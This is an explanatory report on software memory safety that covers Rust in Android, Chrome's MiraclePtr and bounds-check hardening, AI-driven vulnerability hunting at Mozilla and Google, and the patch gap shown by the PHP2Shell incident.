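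About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines had vulnerabilities at the rate Google gives for C and C++, they would contain about 200, and people should have found 80 to 100 of them by now, but they found only one. Vander Stoep suggested that the checks the compiler still makes in unsafe code, the habit of wrapping such code in small modules, and closer review might explain this. Android's code for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio used to measure distance, had only two uses of `unsafe` in 2022. While reviewing them closely, developers noticed a possible race condition and guarded against it.

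### Whether safe code takes longer to write

Vander Stoep's 2025 data suggest that Android didn't have to choose between fewer vulnerabilities and faster development when it adopted Rust. This matters because programmers often complain that Rust's compiler slows them down, and a company might reasonably accept more vulnerabilities to finish its products sooner.

He compared Rust with C++ on three measures. Developers at Google send each change to colleagues for review and revise it until the reviewers approve it. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size, and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers sometimes have to withdraw an approved change because it causes problems, which is called a rollback. For medium and large changes, the rollback rate for Rust was about a quarter of the rate for C++.

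To make the comparison fair, Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes within four size groups. Rust code does slightly more per line, so a Rust change may accomplish a little more than a C++ change of the same size. He included only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust changes needed fewer revisions throughout 2023 to 2025. Their advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the team had gained experience.

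These controls don't account for the kind of work being done. Android's developers mostly use Rust for new components, while much of their C++ work involves changing old ones. Changing an old component can break other code that depends on it, which would make a rollback more likely in any language. Developers also weren't assigned languages at random, so the most capable or enthusiastic may have chosen Rust. The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of the language, but nothing in the data suggests that Rust made the team slower.

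Safe code can also make some other protections unnecessary. Developers often run risky C++ in a separate process with few permissions, called a sandbox, so that an attacker who takes over the process can't do much. Each extra process uses memory and takes time to communicate with the others. Because the ultra-wideband code was in Rust, Android's developers could run it inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes of memory.

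These savings come after an initial investment. Developers have to learn the language, and experts have to build safe modules for them. New Rust code also has to work with the old C++, so Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 and developed its own tools to connect the languages. Kern argues that the investment is worthwhile at a large scale, because at Google a small team of experts maintains safe libraries for thousands of developers. A company with a dozen programmers can't spread the cost as widely, although it can use Rust and many of its libraries for free.

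### Government support and the pace of change

US agencies have adopted much of Google's position. In early 2024, the White House urged the technology industry to move to memory-safe languages, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The National Security Agency and CISA published joint guidance on these languages in June 2025. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them the "most comprehensive mitigation" for memory errors.

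The guidance is more cautious than that phrase suggests. The agencies asked organisations to consider whether a safe language is practical for them, and NSA (2025) stressed that adopting one doesn't require a complete rewrite. The agencies also explained how to make C and C++ safer where a switch isn't feasible. They acknowledged, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, that other languages sometimes remain "practical necessities".

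The endorsement adds little independent evidence, because the agencies relied partly on Google's evidence. According to CPO Magazine, their case study was Android, where the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety errors fell from 76% to 24%. Android is an unusually favourable case, because its developers write a lot of new code and one company directs most of the work. Writing new code in a safe language would help much less in a program that rarely changes, because its developers introduce few new errors.

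Most organisations also depend on software that other people wrote. CISA and the FBI found in 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects were in memory-unsafe languages. In the 2026 talk, Rebert listed this supply chain as one of the remaining gaps, along with the high cost of preventing use-after-free errors in existing C and C++. He suggested that the industry might finish its move to memory safety in 2060, or in 2035 if AI can translate old code quickly enough, and put a question mark after both dates.

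## The case for hardening the C++ that remains

Even if the industry finishes its move to memory-safe languages by 2035, people will depend on old C++ until then. Yasuda (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, put Google's C++ at around a billion lines, and Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, wrote that billions of lines are in production across the industry. Supporters of hardening want to change the tools around this code, mainly the compiler, the standard library and the allocator, so that undiscovered memory errors do no harm.

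Rebert and Kern's criticism that attackers regularly bypass mitigations applies to measures such as stack canaries, which check for damage only after a bad write has happened. Many newer protections block the bad access or ensure that it reaches nothing useful to an attacker.

Chrome is the best-documented example. The vast majority of its code is still C++, and the Chrome security team calls hardening its critical first line of defence (Google, *Stronger with every update*, 2026).

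### How an attacker gets out of a web page

Chrome runs as several processes. A renderer process displays a page and runs its JavaScript inside a sandbox. The browser process coordinates the others and has far more access to the computer. An attacker therefore usually needs one vulnerability to take over a renderer and another to escape the sandbox through the operating system or a more privileged part of Chrome.

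Google (2022) sorted 100 recent high-severity Chrome bugs by cause and by the process they affected. Use-after-free errors were the largest group in the browser process. In Google's experience, these errors usually occur when one programmer makes a reasonable assumption about how long some data will last and a later change elsewhere breaks it. Google decided to protect the privileged processes first, because every attack that escapes through Chrome itself has to pass through one of them.

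### Keeping different kinds of object apart

The use-after-free attack in the first section worked because the allocator gave a new button the memory that a piece of text used to occupy. Chrome's allocator, PartitionAlloc, restricts this kind of reuse.

PartitionAlloc divides the heap into partitions. A partition can hold objects of certain types, sizes or lifetimes, and Chromium at one stage had separate partitions for the elements of a web page, the objects that describe its layout, and buffers. Chromium's *PartitionAlloc Design* describes what happens when a program requests and releases memory:

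1. The allocator looks in the partition the program has asked for, which has its own range of addresses.
2. Within that range, it picks a page of memory reserved for one "bucket", meaning objects of about the same size.
3. When the program has released everything on the page, the allocator returns the physical memory to the operating system but keeps the addresses reserved for the same partition and bucket.

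If text and buttons are in separate partitions, a stale pointer to text can never end up pointing to a button.

The allocator also has to protect its own records, because an attacker who altered them could choose where the next object goes. PartitionAlloc keeps most of these records away from the program's objects, with inaccessible memory on either side. The exception is the list of free slots, because each free slot holds the address of the next. PartitionAlloc stores that address with its bytes reversed, so that a partial overwrite will probably produce an unusable address. It also stores a second copy in a different encoding to help detect tampering.

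This separation doesn't help when two objects share a partition and a bucket. It also doesn't cover the largest allocations, because permanently reserving addresses for them would be too wasteful. In July 2026 Google was adding a further division between object types that contain pointers and those that don't. That would keep an attacker's plain text away from any object holding the address of code.

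### How MiraclePtr disarms a stale pointer

MiraclePtr delays the reuse of released memory until no protected pointer refers to it. Google compared about ten designs before choosing one that counts references. Developers replace an ordinary pointer in an object with a special type, `raw_ptr`:

```cpp
struct Toolbar {
  raw_ptr<Button> button;    // previously: Button* button;
};
```

The allocator sets aside four extra bytes in each block of memory for a hidden count of the `raw_ptr` pointers that refer to it. Suppose the program deletes a button that a toolbar still points to:

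| What the program does | Count | State of the button's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the button | 0 | in use |
| Stores its address in the toolbar | 1 | in use |
| Deletes the button | 1 | quarantined and overwritten with a fixed pattern |
| Uses the button through the toolbar | 1 | still quarantined |
| Deletes the toolbar | 0 | free for reuse |

In the fourth step the program still makes its mistake, but no new object occupies the memory, so the attacker has nothing to take over. Chromium's developer guide *raw_ptr&lt;T&gt;* gives the pattern as the byte EF repeated. If the program follows those bytes as an address, it usually crashes because the address is invalid.

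Google rewrote more than 15,000 pointers in Chrome this way. It turned the protection on for the browser process on Windows and Android in June 2022, and by June 2023 had extended it to macOS, Linux and ChromeOS and to every type of process except renderers. By January 2024, Google had received 168 reports of use-after-free errors in the processes and on the platforms that had MiraclePtr. MiraclePtr had neutralised 57% of these errors, compared with the roughly 50% Google had predicted. Part of the gain came from also protecting pointers that Chrome saves with a function to run later, which covered 39 more bugs.

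A sample of 168 puts the true share between roughly 50% and 65%. Google also initially ignored MiraclePtr when it set severity and rewards, so researchers had little reason to avoid reporting protected bugs. Google has since changed that policy, and Chromium's severity guidelines now rate a use-after-free that MiraclePtr protects against one level lower, for example medium instead of high, which complicates comparisons of severe bugs over time.

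Neutralising 57% of the bugs doesn't necessarily prevent 57% of attacks, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. About 72 of the 168 reports, or nearly four a month, described errors that MiraclePtr didn't stop. Attackers would have to search longer for a usable flaw, but they could still find one.

MiraclePtr also helped Google find bugs, because it produces recognisable crashes that developers can pick out of the reports users' computers send. In one year, people found six critical vulnerabilities in the standard version of Chrome, five of them while investigating MiraclePtr crashes. Google fixed another bug found this way, CVE-2022-3038, in Chrome 105. Several months later, its threat analysts found attackers exploiting it in a different Chromium-based browser, whose maker hadn't yet shipped the fix.

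### What MiraclePtr costs and what it misses

The main drawback is higher memory use. In the 2024 measurements, the browser process used 5.5–8% more memory on desktop computers and about 2% more on Android. Across all of Chrome's processes, the increase was 1–3%. The quarantine, which Google had worried about, accounted for only 0.01% of the browser process's memory in 2022. Most of the increase came from the four-byte counts. PartitionAlloc allocates blocks in fixed sizes, so with the count added, a request for exactly 4,096 bytes no longer fits in a 4,096-byte block and takes a 5,120-byte one.

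Chrome's page-loading times stayed the same, but tabs on Android took 1.5% longer to start. Google could accept the extra memory partly because earlier work on PartitionAlloc had cut Chrome's memory use by 10–25%.

Google limited the overhead by leaving many pointers unprotected. Developers mostly use `raw_ptr` for pointers stored inside objects. Pointers in local variables, which last only while a function runs, remain ordinary pointers because they change so often that counting them would slow the program. Developers can also exempt a pointer in code where speed is critical.

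*MiracleObject* (haraken, 2023) was an engineer's draft proposal for protecting those local pointers. By July 2026 Google was deploying MiracleObject in the process that handles graphics. Google hoped to neutralise up to 90% of use-after-free errors on that process's main thread, and accepted that some of the code would run more slowly.

Chrome still has serious use-after-free errors. Google's *Security Fixes and Rewards* (2026), from August, lists critical ones in WebGL, Aura and Skia, as well as an out-of-bounds write in ANGLE. Skia and ANGLE are graphics libraries to which Google was still extending its protections. PartitionAlloc had been running in Skia only since early 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026). In November, attackers exploited a use-after-free in Chrome's XML component before Google had a fix. Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited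 XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counted it as the eighth Chrome zero-day exploited that year. Nobody knows how many would have been exploited without MiraclePtr, but it hasn't made such attacks impossible.

### Scudo and the bug in CrabbyAVIF

Android's default allocator, Scudo, protects each large block of memory by placing a guard page, which the program may not read or write, on either side of it. A page is the smallest piece of memory for which the operating system can set permissions, typically a few thousand bytes. If the program reads or writes past the end of the block and into the guard page, the processor stops it immediately. Small allocations don't get this protection, because surrounding every 20-byte object with whole pages would waste a great deal of memory.

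The one potential vulnerability that Google found in Android's Rust was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in the CrabbyAVIF image library. The Scudo memory allocator made it impossible to exploit by placing a guard page after the buffer. The overflow was linear, meaning that it wrote one byte after another past the end of the buffer, so it couldn't skip over the guard page. A write that jumped far past the end might have landed beyond the page.

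Scudo also helped reveal the bug by making the program crash instead of silently corrupting memory. Vander Stoep found that Android's crash reports hadn't clearly identified the cause as an overflow, which slowed the response. Google has since corrected the reports. Google also assigned the bug CVE-2025-48530 so that device makers would treat the patch as urgent, although the flaw never reached a public release.

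The overflow might have been exploitable on the Android devices that use a different allocator. Google is working with manufacturers to make Scudo mandatory. Until then, it will issue CVEs for sufficiently severe flaws even when Scudo would block them. This is only one bug, but it shows why a project that adopts Rust may still want a hardened allocator to catch mistakes in its unsafe code.

### Adding the missing bounds checks

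Out-of-bounds errors made up 40% of the memory errors that attackers were known to have exploited between mid-2014 and the end of 2023. That figure comes from Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), whose researchers couldn't classify another 11%. C++ can make the same bounds checks as a safe language wherever the program has the length available:

```cpp
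int a(const std::vector<int>& v, size_t i) { return v[i]; }  // can check i
int b(const int* p, size_t i)              { return p[i]; }  // no length to check
int c(std::span<const int> s, size_t i)    { return s[i]; }  // can check i
```

The first function uses a vector, C++'s standard resizable array, which stores its own length. By default, the standard library doesn't compare `i` with that length. A hardened library does, and it stops the program if `i` is too large. Developers only have to recompile the function with the hardened library, without changing its code.

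Google turned on this hardening in Chrome in 2022, using libc++, a version of the library. The company then spent more than a year extending it to the servers behind services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. Engineers feared that the checks would be too slow and would turn hidden errors into outages, so they enabled them first in tests, then in trial systems, and gradually in live services. The tests alone exposed hundreds of bugs that nobody had noticed.

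The checks reduced performance by an average of 0.30%, equivalent to about three extra servers for every thousand. The slowdown is small partly because the compiler can often prove a check unnecessary and remove it, for example in a loop that runs from the first item of a list to the last. Sutter's blog post *Poll* quotes the engineers' final tally, in which only five services opted out completely across hundreds of millions of lines of code, and Google's security team switched off individual checks in seven places.

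By November 2024 the checks had uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expected the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by invalid memory accesses, fell by 30% across its live services. Most of these figures concern bugs and reliability, and Google didn't report how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. More direct evidence about security comes from Google's internal red team, staff who try to break into the company's own systems. The checks disrupted one of the team's attacks and would have prevented an earlier one.

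A hardened library doesn't help the function `b`, because a plain pointer contains only an address. Chrome's developers are replacing such pointers with spans, which they call spanification. A span, as in `c`, holds both an address and a length. The compiler warns wherever code still does arithmetic on a plain pointer, and once a file has no such code left, developers can keep the warning on to block new cases.

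*Q2 2024 Summary from Chrome Security* (Taylor, 2024) reported that the warnings covered 1.5 million lines of Chrome's code in mid-2024. *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that they covered more than 78% of the C++ written by Chromium's developers and close partners, up from 65% a year earlier. By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's first-party code compiled cleanly under the strict warnings. The 97% figure covers a narrower set of code, so the rise from 78% overstates the progress made in 2026.

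Both figures exclude most of the third-party code in Chrome, which ships about 1,700 such components to users. Google has begun to require spans in some of the most important components, including Skia and ANGLE.

Other C++ projects can now get some of these checks with much less effort. The standards committee included a hardened library in C++26, which it completed in March 2026, so developers will be able to add checks to the most common operations by recompiling. Apple's engineers have gone further with WebKit, the engine inside Safari, by applying a restricted form of C++ to more than 4 million lines. They reported that its rules would have prevented most of WebKit's past exploits.

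### Why use-after-free is harder to retrofit

A bounds check compares two numbers when the program accesses memory. To detect a stale pointer, a program has to track which pointers refer to which objects, or delay the reuse of memory. Yasuda reported that the overhead of such methods had fallen a lot but was still several times that of bounds checks. Some companies move part of the work into the processor, as Apple has done in recent iPhones.

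Google has also tried to catch these errors during compilation, when checking costs users nothing. Consider this line, adapted from one of Yasuda's examples:

```cpp
std::string_view sv = StrCat("Hello, ", "world");
```

`StrCat` joins two pieces of text and returns the result as a temporary object. `sv` stores only the address and length of that text, which the program releases at the end of the line, so any later use of `sv` is a use-after-free. Google's engineers labelled the functions in their core libraries to tell the compiler which results depend on which inputs, and improved the compiler's analysis so that it rejects lines like this one.

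They fixed on the order of a thousand existing errors before turning the analysis on for everyone. Yasuda estimated that the analysis would have prevented about 17% of the use-after-free errors that Google detected in its live services. As of mid-2025, it missed many others because it couldn't follow a pointer from one statement to the next. Rust's compiler can, because it relies on borrowing rules that ordinary C++ lacks.

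### What AI bug hunters ran into in Firefox

Defenders rarely see the attacks that their protections prevent. Mozilla saw some in 2026, when it used AI models to search Firefox for vulnerabilities and logged what the models tried.

Like Chrome, Firefox displays pages in sandboxed processes and has a privileged parent process, part of which runs JavaScript. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes, so a change to one prototype can affect many objects:

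```js
Object.prototype.trusted = true;
let visitor = {};
visitor.trusted;               // true, though nobody set it on visitor
```

An attacker who can change a prototype in the parent process may be able to make privileged code do something harmful. Security researchers had sent Mozilla several reports of sandbox escapes that worked this way. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default, so that nothing can change them, instead of fixing each escape separately.

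Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the models tried this route many times and that the frozen prototypes stopped them. Mozilla didn't publish the number of attempts, and some might have failed anyway. But human researchers had succeeded this way before, so the design change probably prevented real escapes. It also shows that hardening can work on flaws other than memory errors.

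Freezing the prototypes completely closed one escape route but did not block the others the models found. The models triggered use-after-free errors in the parent process. They also escaped from RLBox, a tool that isolates third-party libraries inside a Firefox process, through a gap in its checks on data leaving the isolated area.

### Chrome's Rule of 2 and its move to Rust

The Chrome team doesn't expect hardened C++ to be enough on its own. Under its Rule of 2, a piece of code may have at most two of three risky properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in an unsafe language, and running with high privileges. A C++ program that decodes images from the web has the first two, so it must run in a sandbox.

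The extra processes that sandboxes need are a particular problem on Android, where they make the system shut down background apps and tabs more often. Chromium reported that starting a new process sometimes used so many resources that developers couldn't ship a feature at all. The team calls code with all three properties the "doom zone" and says this includes Chrome's network service, a large C++ component that interprets complex data from anyone on the internet. Running a separate copy of the service for each website would limit the damage from an attack but greatly increase the number of processes.

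Rust doesn't count as an unsafe language, so Rust code can handle untrustworthy data in a privileged process without breaking the rule. Chromium has replaced its C++ parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. According to *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025), Chrome 139 was the first release to decode all PNG images in memory-safe code, and the team hopes to do the same for every image format.

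In early 2026 the team also began moving ChildProcessSecurityPolicy, a central part of the browser process, to Rust. This component tracks what each less privileged process may access, so an error there could undermine the separation between websites. The team was testing the Rust version in Canary, Chrome's most experimental release.

Google plans to use Rust for new components and for old ones with a long history of bugs, such as parsers and image decoders. It is building a set of Rust tools so that Chrome's developers can use the language without connecting it to the C++ themselves. Even after years of hardening, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases in mid-2026.

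The Chrome team expects run-time protections to reach "diminishing marginal returns" within the next few years. Run-time checks add more overhead than compiler guarantees, and under the Rule of 2 even heavily protected C++ has to stay in a sandbox when it handles untrustworthy data. The team built many of these protections itself, so it has little reason to understate their value. Its forecast is more convincing for protections against use-after-free errors than for bounds checks, which add very little overhead and which many C++ projects have yet to turn on.

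## The case for finding and fixing more bugs

Bug hunters try to remove bugs from the code, whereas protections such as MiraclePtr leave them in and try to make them harmless. For years browser makers quietly accepted that they would never find every exploitable flaw, and settled for making attacks very expensive. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that AI has changed this. He wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are getting the means to find them all.

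His argument is mostly about the cost of finding bugs. Fuzzers are cheap to run but reach some parts of a browser much better than others. The best human researchers find bugs that fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code, but such researchers are few and their work is slow. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of that work finding it, while a defender has to check every file and can't spend that long on each. If a model can reason about code as well as those researchers, the defender can check every file this way too, and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

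Any program has a finite number of bugs, so the claim depends on whether defenders can find them all. Holley said that in Mozilla's work with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, his team had found no type of vulnerability that humans could discover and the model couldn't. His team also hadn't seen the model find anything that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Some people expect stronger models to uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, in which case the search might never end. Holley doubts they will, because developers divide software like Firefox into modules so that people can reason about it. He added that the argument could fail if AI-written code becomes too complex for humans to understand.

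Holley wrote this after about two months of intensive searching, a short time to judge whether anything remains out of reach. In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

### The record before 2026

Bug hunting already had a long history. Browser makers ran fuzzers around the clock, Google offered continuous fuzzing to open-source projects for free, and companies paid outsiders to report bugs. These efforts removed thousands of bugs, but memory errors still made up about 70% of Chrome's serious bugs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* says browser attacks have relied mainly on such errors for two decades.

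Supporters of prevention blame the method itself, while Holley's account suggests that the searchers simply lacked good tools. The steady share fits both readings.

Early language models didn't help much. Mozilla tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on risky code, but the models raised too many false alarms. Other open-source projects received plausible but wrong AI-written reports, which took seconds to produce and much longer to disprove.

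### How an AI bug-hunting pipeline works

The newer systems can test their own suspicions. Developers put the model inside a harness, a program that lets it read files, write tests and run the software. One of the bugs that Mozilla found this way involved web tables. A cell's `rowspan` is the number of rows it covers, and Firefox caps the number that a page can request. A simplified test looks like this:

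```js
cell.rowSpan = 0;                    // 0 means "all the remaining rows"
for (let i = 0; i < 70000; i++) {
  tbody.append(document.createElement("tr"));
}
```

The special value 0 bypasses the cap because the browser counts the rows itself. Firefox kept the result in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535, so a count of 70,000 would become 4,464. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, probably because they rarely combined this value with so many rows.

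Mozilla, Google and Anthropic each built their own version of the pipeline, with some differences in the order and the details. The main steps are these:

1. **Choosing a file.** Mozilla runs many copies of the model at once and gives each a target file. Anthropic's method, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, introduced, has the model first rank files from 1 to 5. A list of constants gets a 1, and code that interprets data from the internet gets a 5.
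2. **Forming a hypothesis.** The model looks for an assumption that outside input could break. In the table bug, the assumption is that the cap covers every possible row count.
3. **Writing a test case.** The model writes a web page or program that should trigger the bug.
4. **Confirming it.** The harness runs the test in a version of the browser built with AddressSanitizer. If nothing happens, the model can revise the test or drop the idea.
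5. **Filtering.** In Chrome's system, a separate "critic" model reviews the finding. It reads notes in which Chrome's developers explain which parts of the browser trust which others, so it can reject reports of behaviour that the design allows.
6. **Removing duplicates.** Software compares the report with known bugs, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer.
7. **Drafting a fix.** Google's agents write several candidate fixes, a critic picks the best, and other agents write tests for it. A developer then reviews the result.

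Finding sandbox escapes requires a different setup. Mozilla lets the model rewrite Firefox's source code to imitate an attacker who already controls a page's process, provided the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. The model then has to break into the privileged parent process. Fuzzers struggle with this part of the browser. A logic error may not trigger a sanitizer, in which case the test has to demonstrate the harm directly, for instance by reading a file that should be off limits.

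Google's models search the source code without running it, and a later stage reproduces the bugs. Google scans the same code repeatedly, because a model can miss a bug on one run and find it on the next. Checking and sorting a report used to take a person from 5 minutes to more than half an hour. Google estimates that automating this work saves hundreds of hours a month.

The models are less reliable at judging how serious a bug is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 Mythos findings had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. A team that trusted those ratings would have worked on the wrong bugs first.

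### Firefox's 423 fixes in April

Mozilla began with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web, the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 distinct reports, 22 of which Mozilla confirmed as security bugs. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity and fixed all 22 in Firefox 148.

Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs each month in 2025, for a total of 258. In 2026, it fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April figure was about 1.6 times the total for all of 2025.

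| Source of the April fixes | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Outside researchers | 41 |

Mozilla's AI pipeline therefore accounted for about 80% of the fixes. Outside researchers contributed 41, nearly twice the average monthly total from all sources in 2025. Some of these researchers may also have used AI.

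Of the 271 bugs in the first row, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate one would need unusual and complicated steps from the victim. Low-severity bugs, such as crashes that an attacker can't use, do users little harm.

Mozilla usually rates a bug by its symptoms, such as a use-after-free that AddressSanitizer reports, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Its developers would rather fix a harmless bug than spend days proving it harmless. The figure of 180 high-severity bugs is therefore not a count of working attacks, and an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to get past the sandbox.

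Most of the bugs found were probably memory errors. Firefox 150's security advisory grouped 316 internally discovered bugs, including those Mythos found, under three CVEs that The Next Web describes as memory-safety entries. Holley's answer to people who would prefer Rust is that Mozilla helped pioneer the language but can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++.

More than 100 people contributed code to the work, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. A company without a team of that size could find hundreds of bugs this way but be unable to fix them.

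### Chrome's 1,072 fixes

Google had similar results, fixing 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The next release fixed 370 more, and the year's total passed 1,800 by late July, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* reported that software makers including Apple, Microsoft and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of bugs or releasing patches faster.

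Google also searches code before it reaches users. Its AI tools examine every change to Chrome at least once a day, and in May they blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical. That is far fewer than 1,072, but each catch may be more valuable because a vulnerability caught before release never endangers anyone. Catching bugs at this stage lowers the introduction rate, as a safe language does.

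Checking each change is hard because an edit that looks harmless in one file can break an assumption in another. Google uses its models to look for such interactions, which traditional tools often miss. It still runs fuzzers, which are especially good at finding bugs that occur only when seemingly unrelated operations are combined.

### Reaching old code and logic errors

Bug hunters can search the old C++ that Google's strategy leaves in place. One of the bugs in Mozilla's sample was 20 years old and involved XSLT, a language for transforming web documents. Firefox kept using a pointer to an entry in a table after another operation had moved the table, the same mistake as in the earlier Rust example with `push`. Another bug, in the code for the web-form element `<legend>`, was 15 years old.

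Bug hunters can also find flaws that no memory-safe language would prevent. The bug that convinced many of Chrome's engineers of AI's potential was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for 13 years. An attacker who controlled a renderer could trick the browser process into reading the user's files. SecurityWeek attributes the bug to insufficient data validation, so the browser process accepted a request it should have refused.

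In Firefox, a compromised page process could send a wallpaper image for the parent process to decode. This design exposed a privileged process to an untrusted file, so a bug in the image decoder would have let an attacker escape the sandbox. No single line of code was wrong, so to find the flaw, the model had to work out which process trusted which data.

Another Firefox bug was in the compiler that turns web programs into machine code while they run. Because of a mistaken comparison, the compiler removed a step that prepared an object for use, which could have let a web page read and write arbitrary memory. Writing the compiler in Rust wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Rust checks the compiler's own code, not the machine code the compiler produces.

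### The patch gap

The main objection to this approach is that a fix reveals the flaw to attackers. Chrome and Firefox are open source, so anyone can read a change, work out what it corrects and attack people who haven't updated. Google calls the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users the "patch gap".

AI makes the gap more dangerous. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. The model produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials, or 72.4%, as Help Net Security reports. An exploit of the JavaScript engine alone would still leave an attacker inside Firefox's sandbox. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos could also combine such exploits into complete attacks, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to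 it.

Whether a fix helps a particular user therefore depends on how soon they install it. If nobody fixes a flaw, it may remain for years, and an attacker may find it independently. Publishing a fix removes the danger for users who install it but raises it for everyone who hasn't yet. Each published fix leaves people who never update worse off, though it probably helps those who update within days. Better AI tools make it riskier both to leave flaws unfixed and to publish fixes, because attackers can use the tools to discover old flaws and study new fixes.

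Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Holley that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch their software and deliver the patches quickly.

Browser makers are trying to shorten the gap at each stage. A Chrome fix normally takes weeks to move from the public source code to the version most people use, so Google copies serious fixes directly into that version. In July it was moving to weekly security updates and testing two a week. If fixes become ready at random times, they wait an average of 3.5 days for a weekly update and 1.75 days for a twice-weekly one.

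After that, the user still has to restart the browser. Google can find and fix a bug, then test and release the fix, within a day or two of receiving a report. If a user then leaves Chrome open for a week, that wait may be most of the delay. Since Chrome 150, the Mac version has restarted itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

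Mozilla keeps the reports behind security fixes private until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Attackers can still study the changed code, but they don't get the test case that triggers the bug.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The PHP2Shell episode shows how the patch gap works in software that doesn't update itself. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

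Both flaws were memory errors. People who write websites in PHP don't manage memory themselves, but the program that runs their code is in C. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how each one worked:

- PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request hit the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave an internal record half-finished and later treat it as complete, which corrupted memory. On some common servers, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran.
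- A fatal error at the wrong point could leave PHP holding a pointer to memory from an earlier request. A later request could then use that memory, a use-after-free.

Developers had seen the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing an issue found by an outside audit. They didn't know of a way to exploit it, and every fix they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party PHP extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled. The foundation called the delay a structural failure.

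In August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with AI help, reported a way to exploit the problem. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, so the two may have used similar tools, but the coincidence still suggests that attackers with good models could have found the flaw too. Amazon detected some exploitation before the fixes came out. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, notes that those attackers had either stolen the details or discovered the flaws themselves.

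The foundation had planned to give large hosting companies the fixes before telling the public. But the two CVE numbers began circulating online the day before the release, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the leak forced the developers to publish early. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. One security startup built a working exploit in less than a day.

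Most of these attempts seem to have failed. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) recorded about 209,000 attempts against GreyNoise's monitoring servers in the first week, but only two succeeded, both from one address on 28 October. German officials had expected attackers to move much faster and thought the flaws were harder to exploit than they had first appeared. But Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network with links to the US government.

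The episode went fairly well for supporters of bug hunting. Researchers found a dangerous flaw that was more than a decade old, and many large sites had the fix before mass attacks began. But PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years, so better searching alone would not have protected anyone. Website owners also have to install PHP updates themselves or rely on a hosting company to do it, and many servers were still unpatched at the end of October.

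PHP also has far fewer people to handle reports than Chrome or Firefox. Between July and October its security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In November the developers fixed another seven critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of them resulted from an incomplete fix in October. Administrators who had rushed to install the October update had to install another.

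## What falling and rising vulnerability counts can prove

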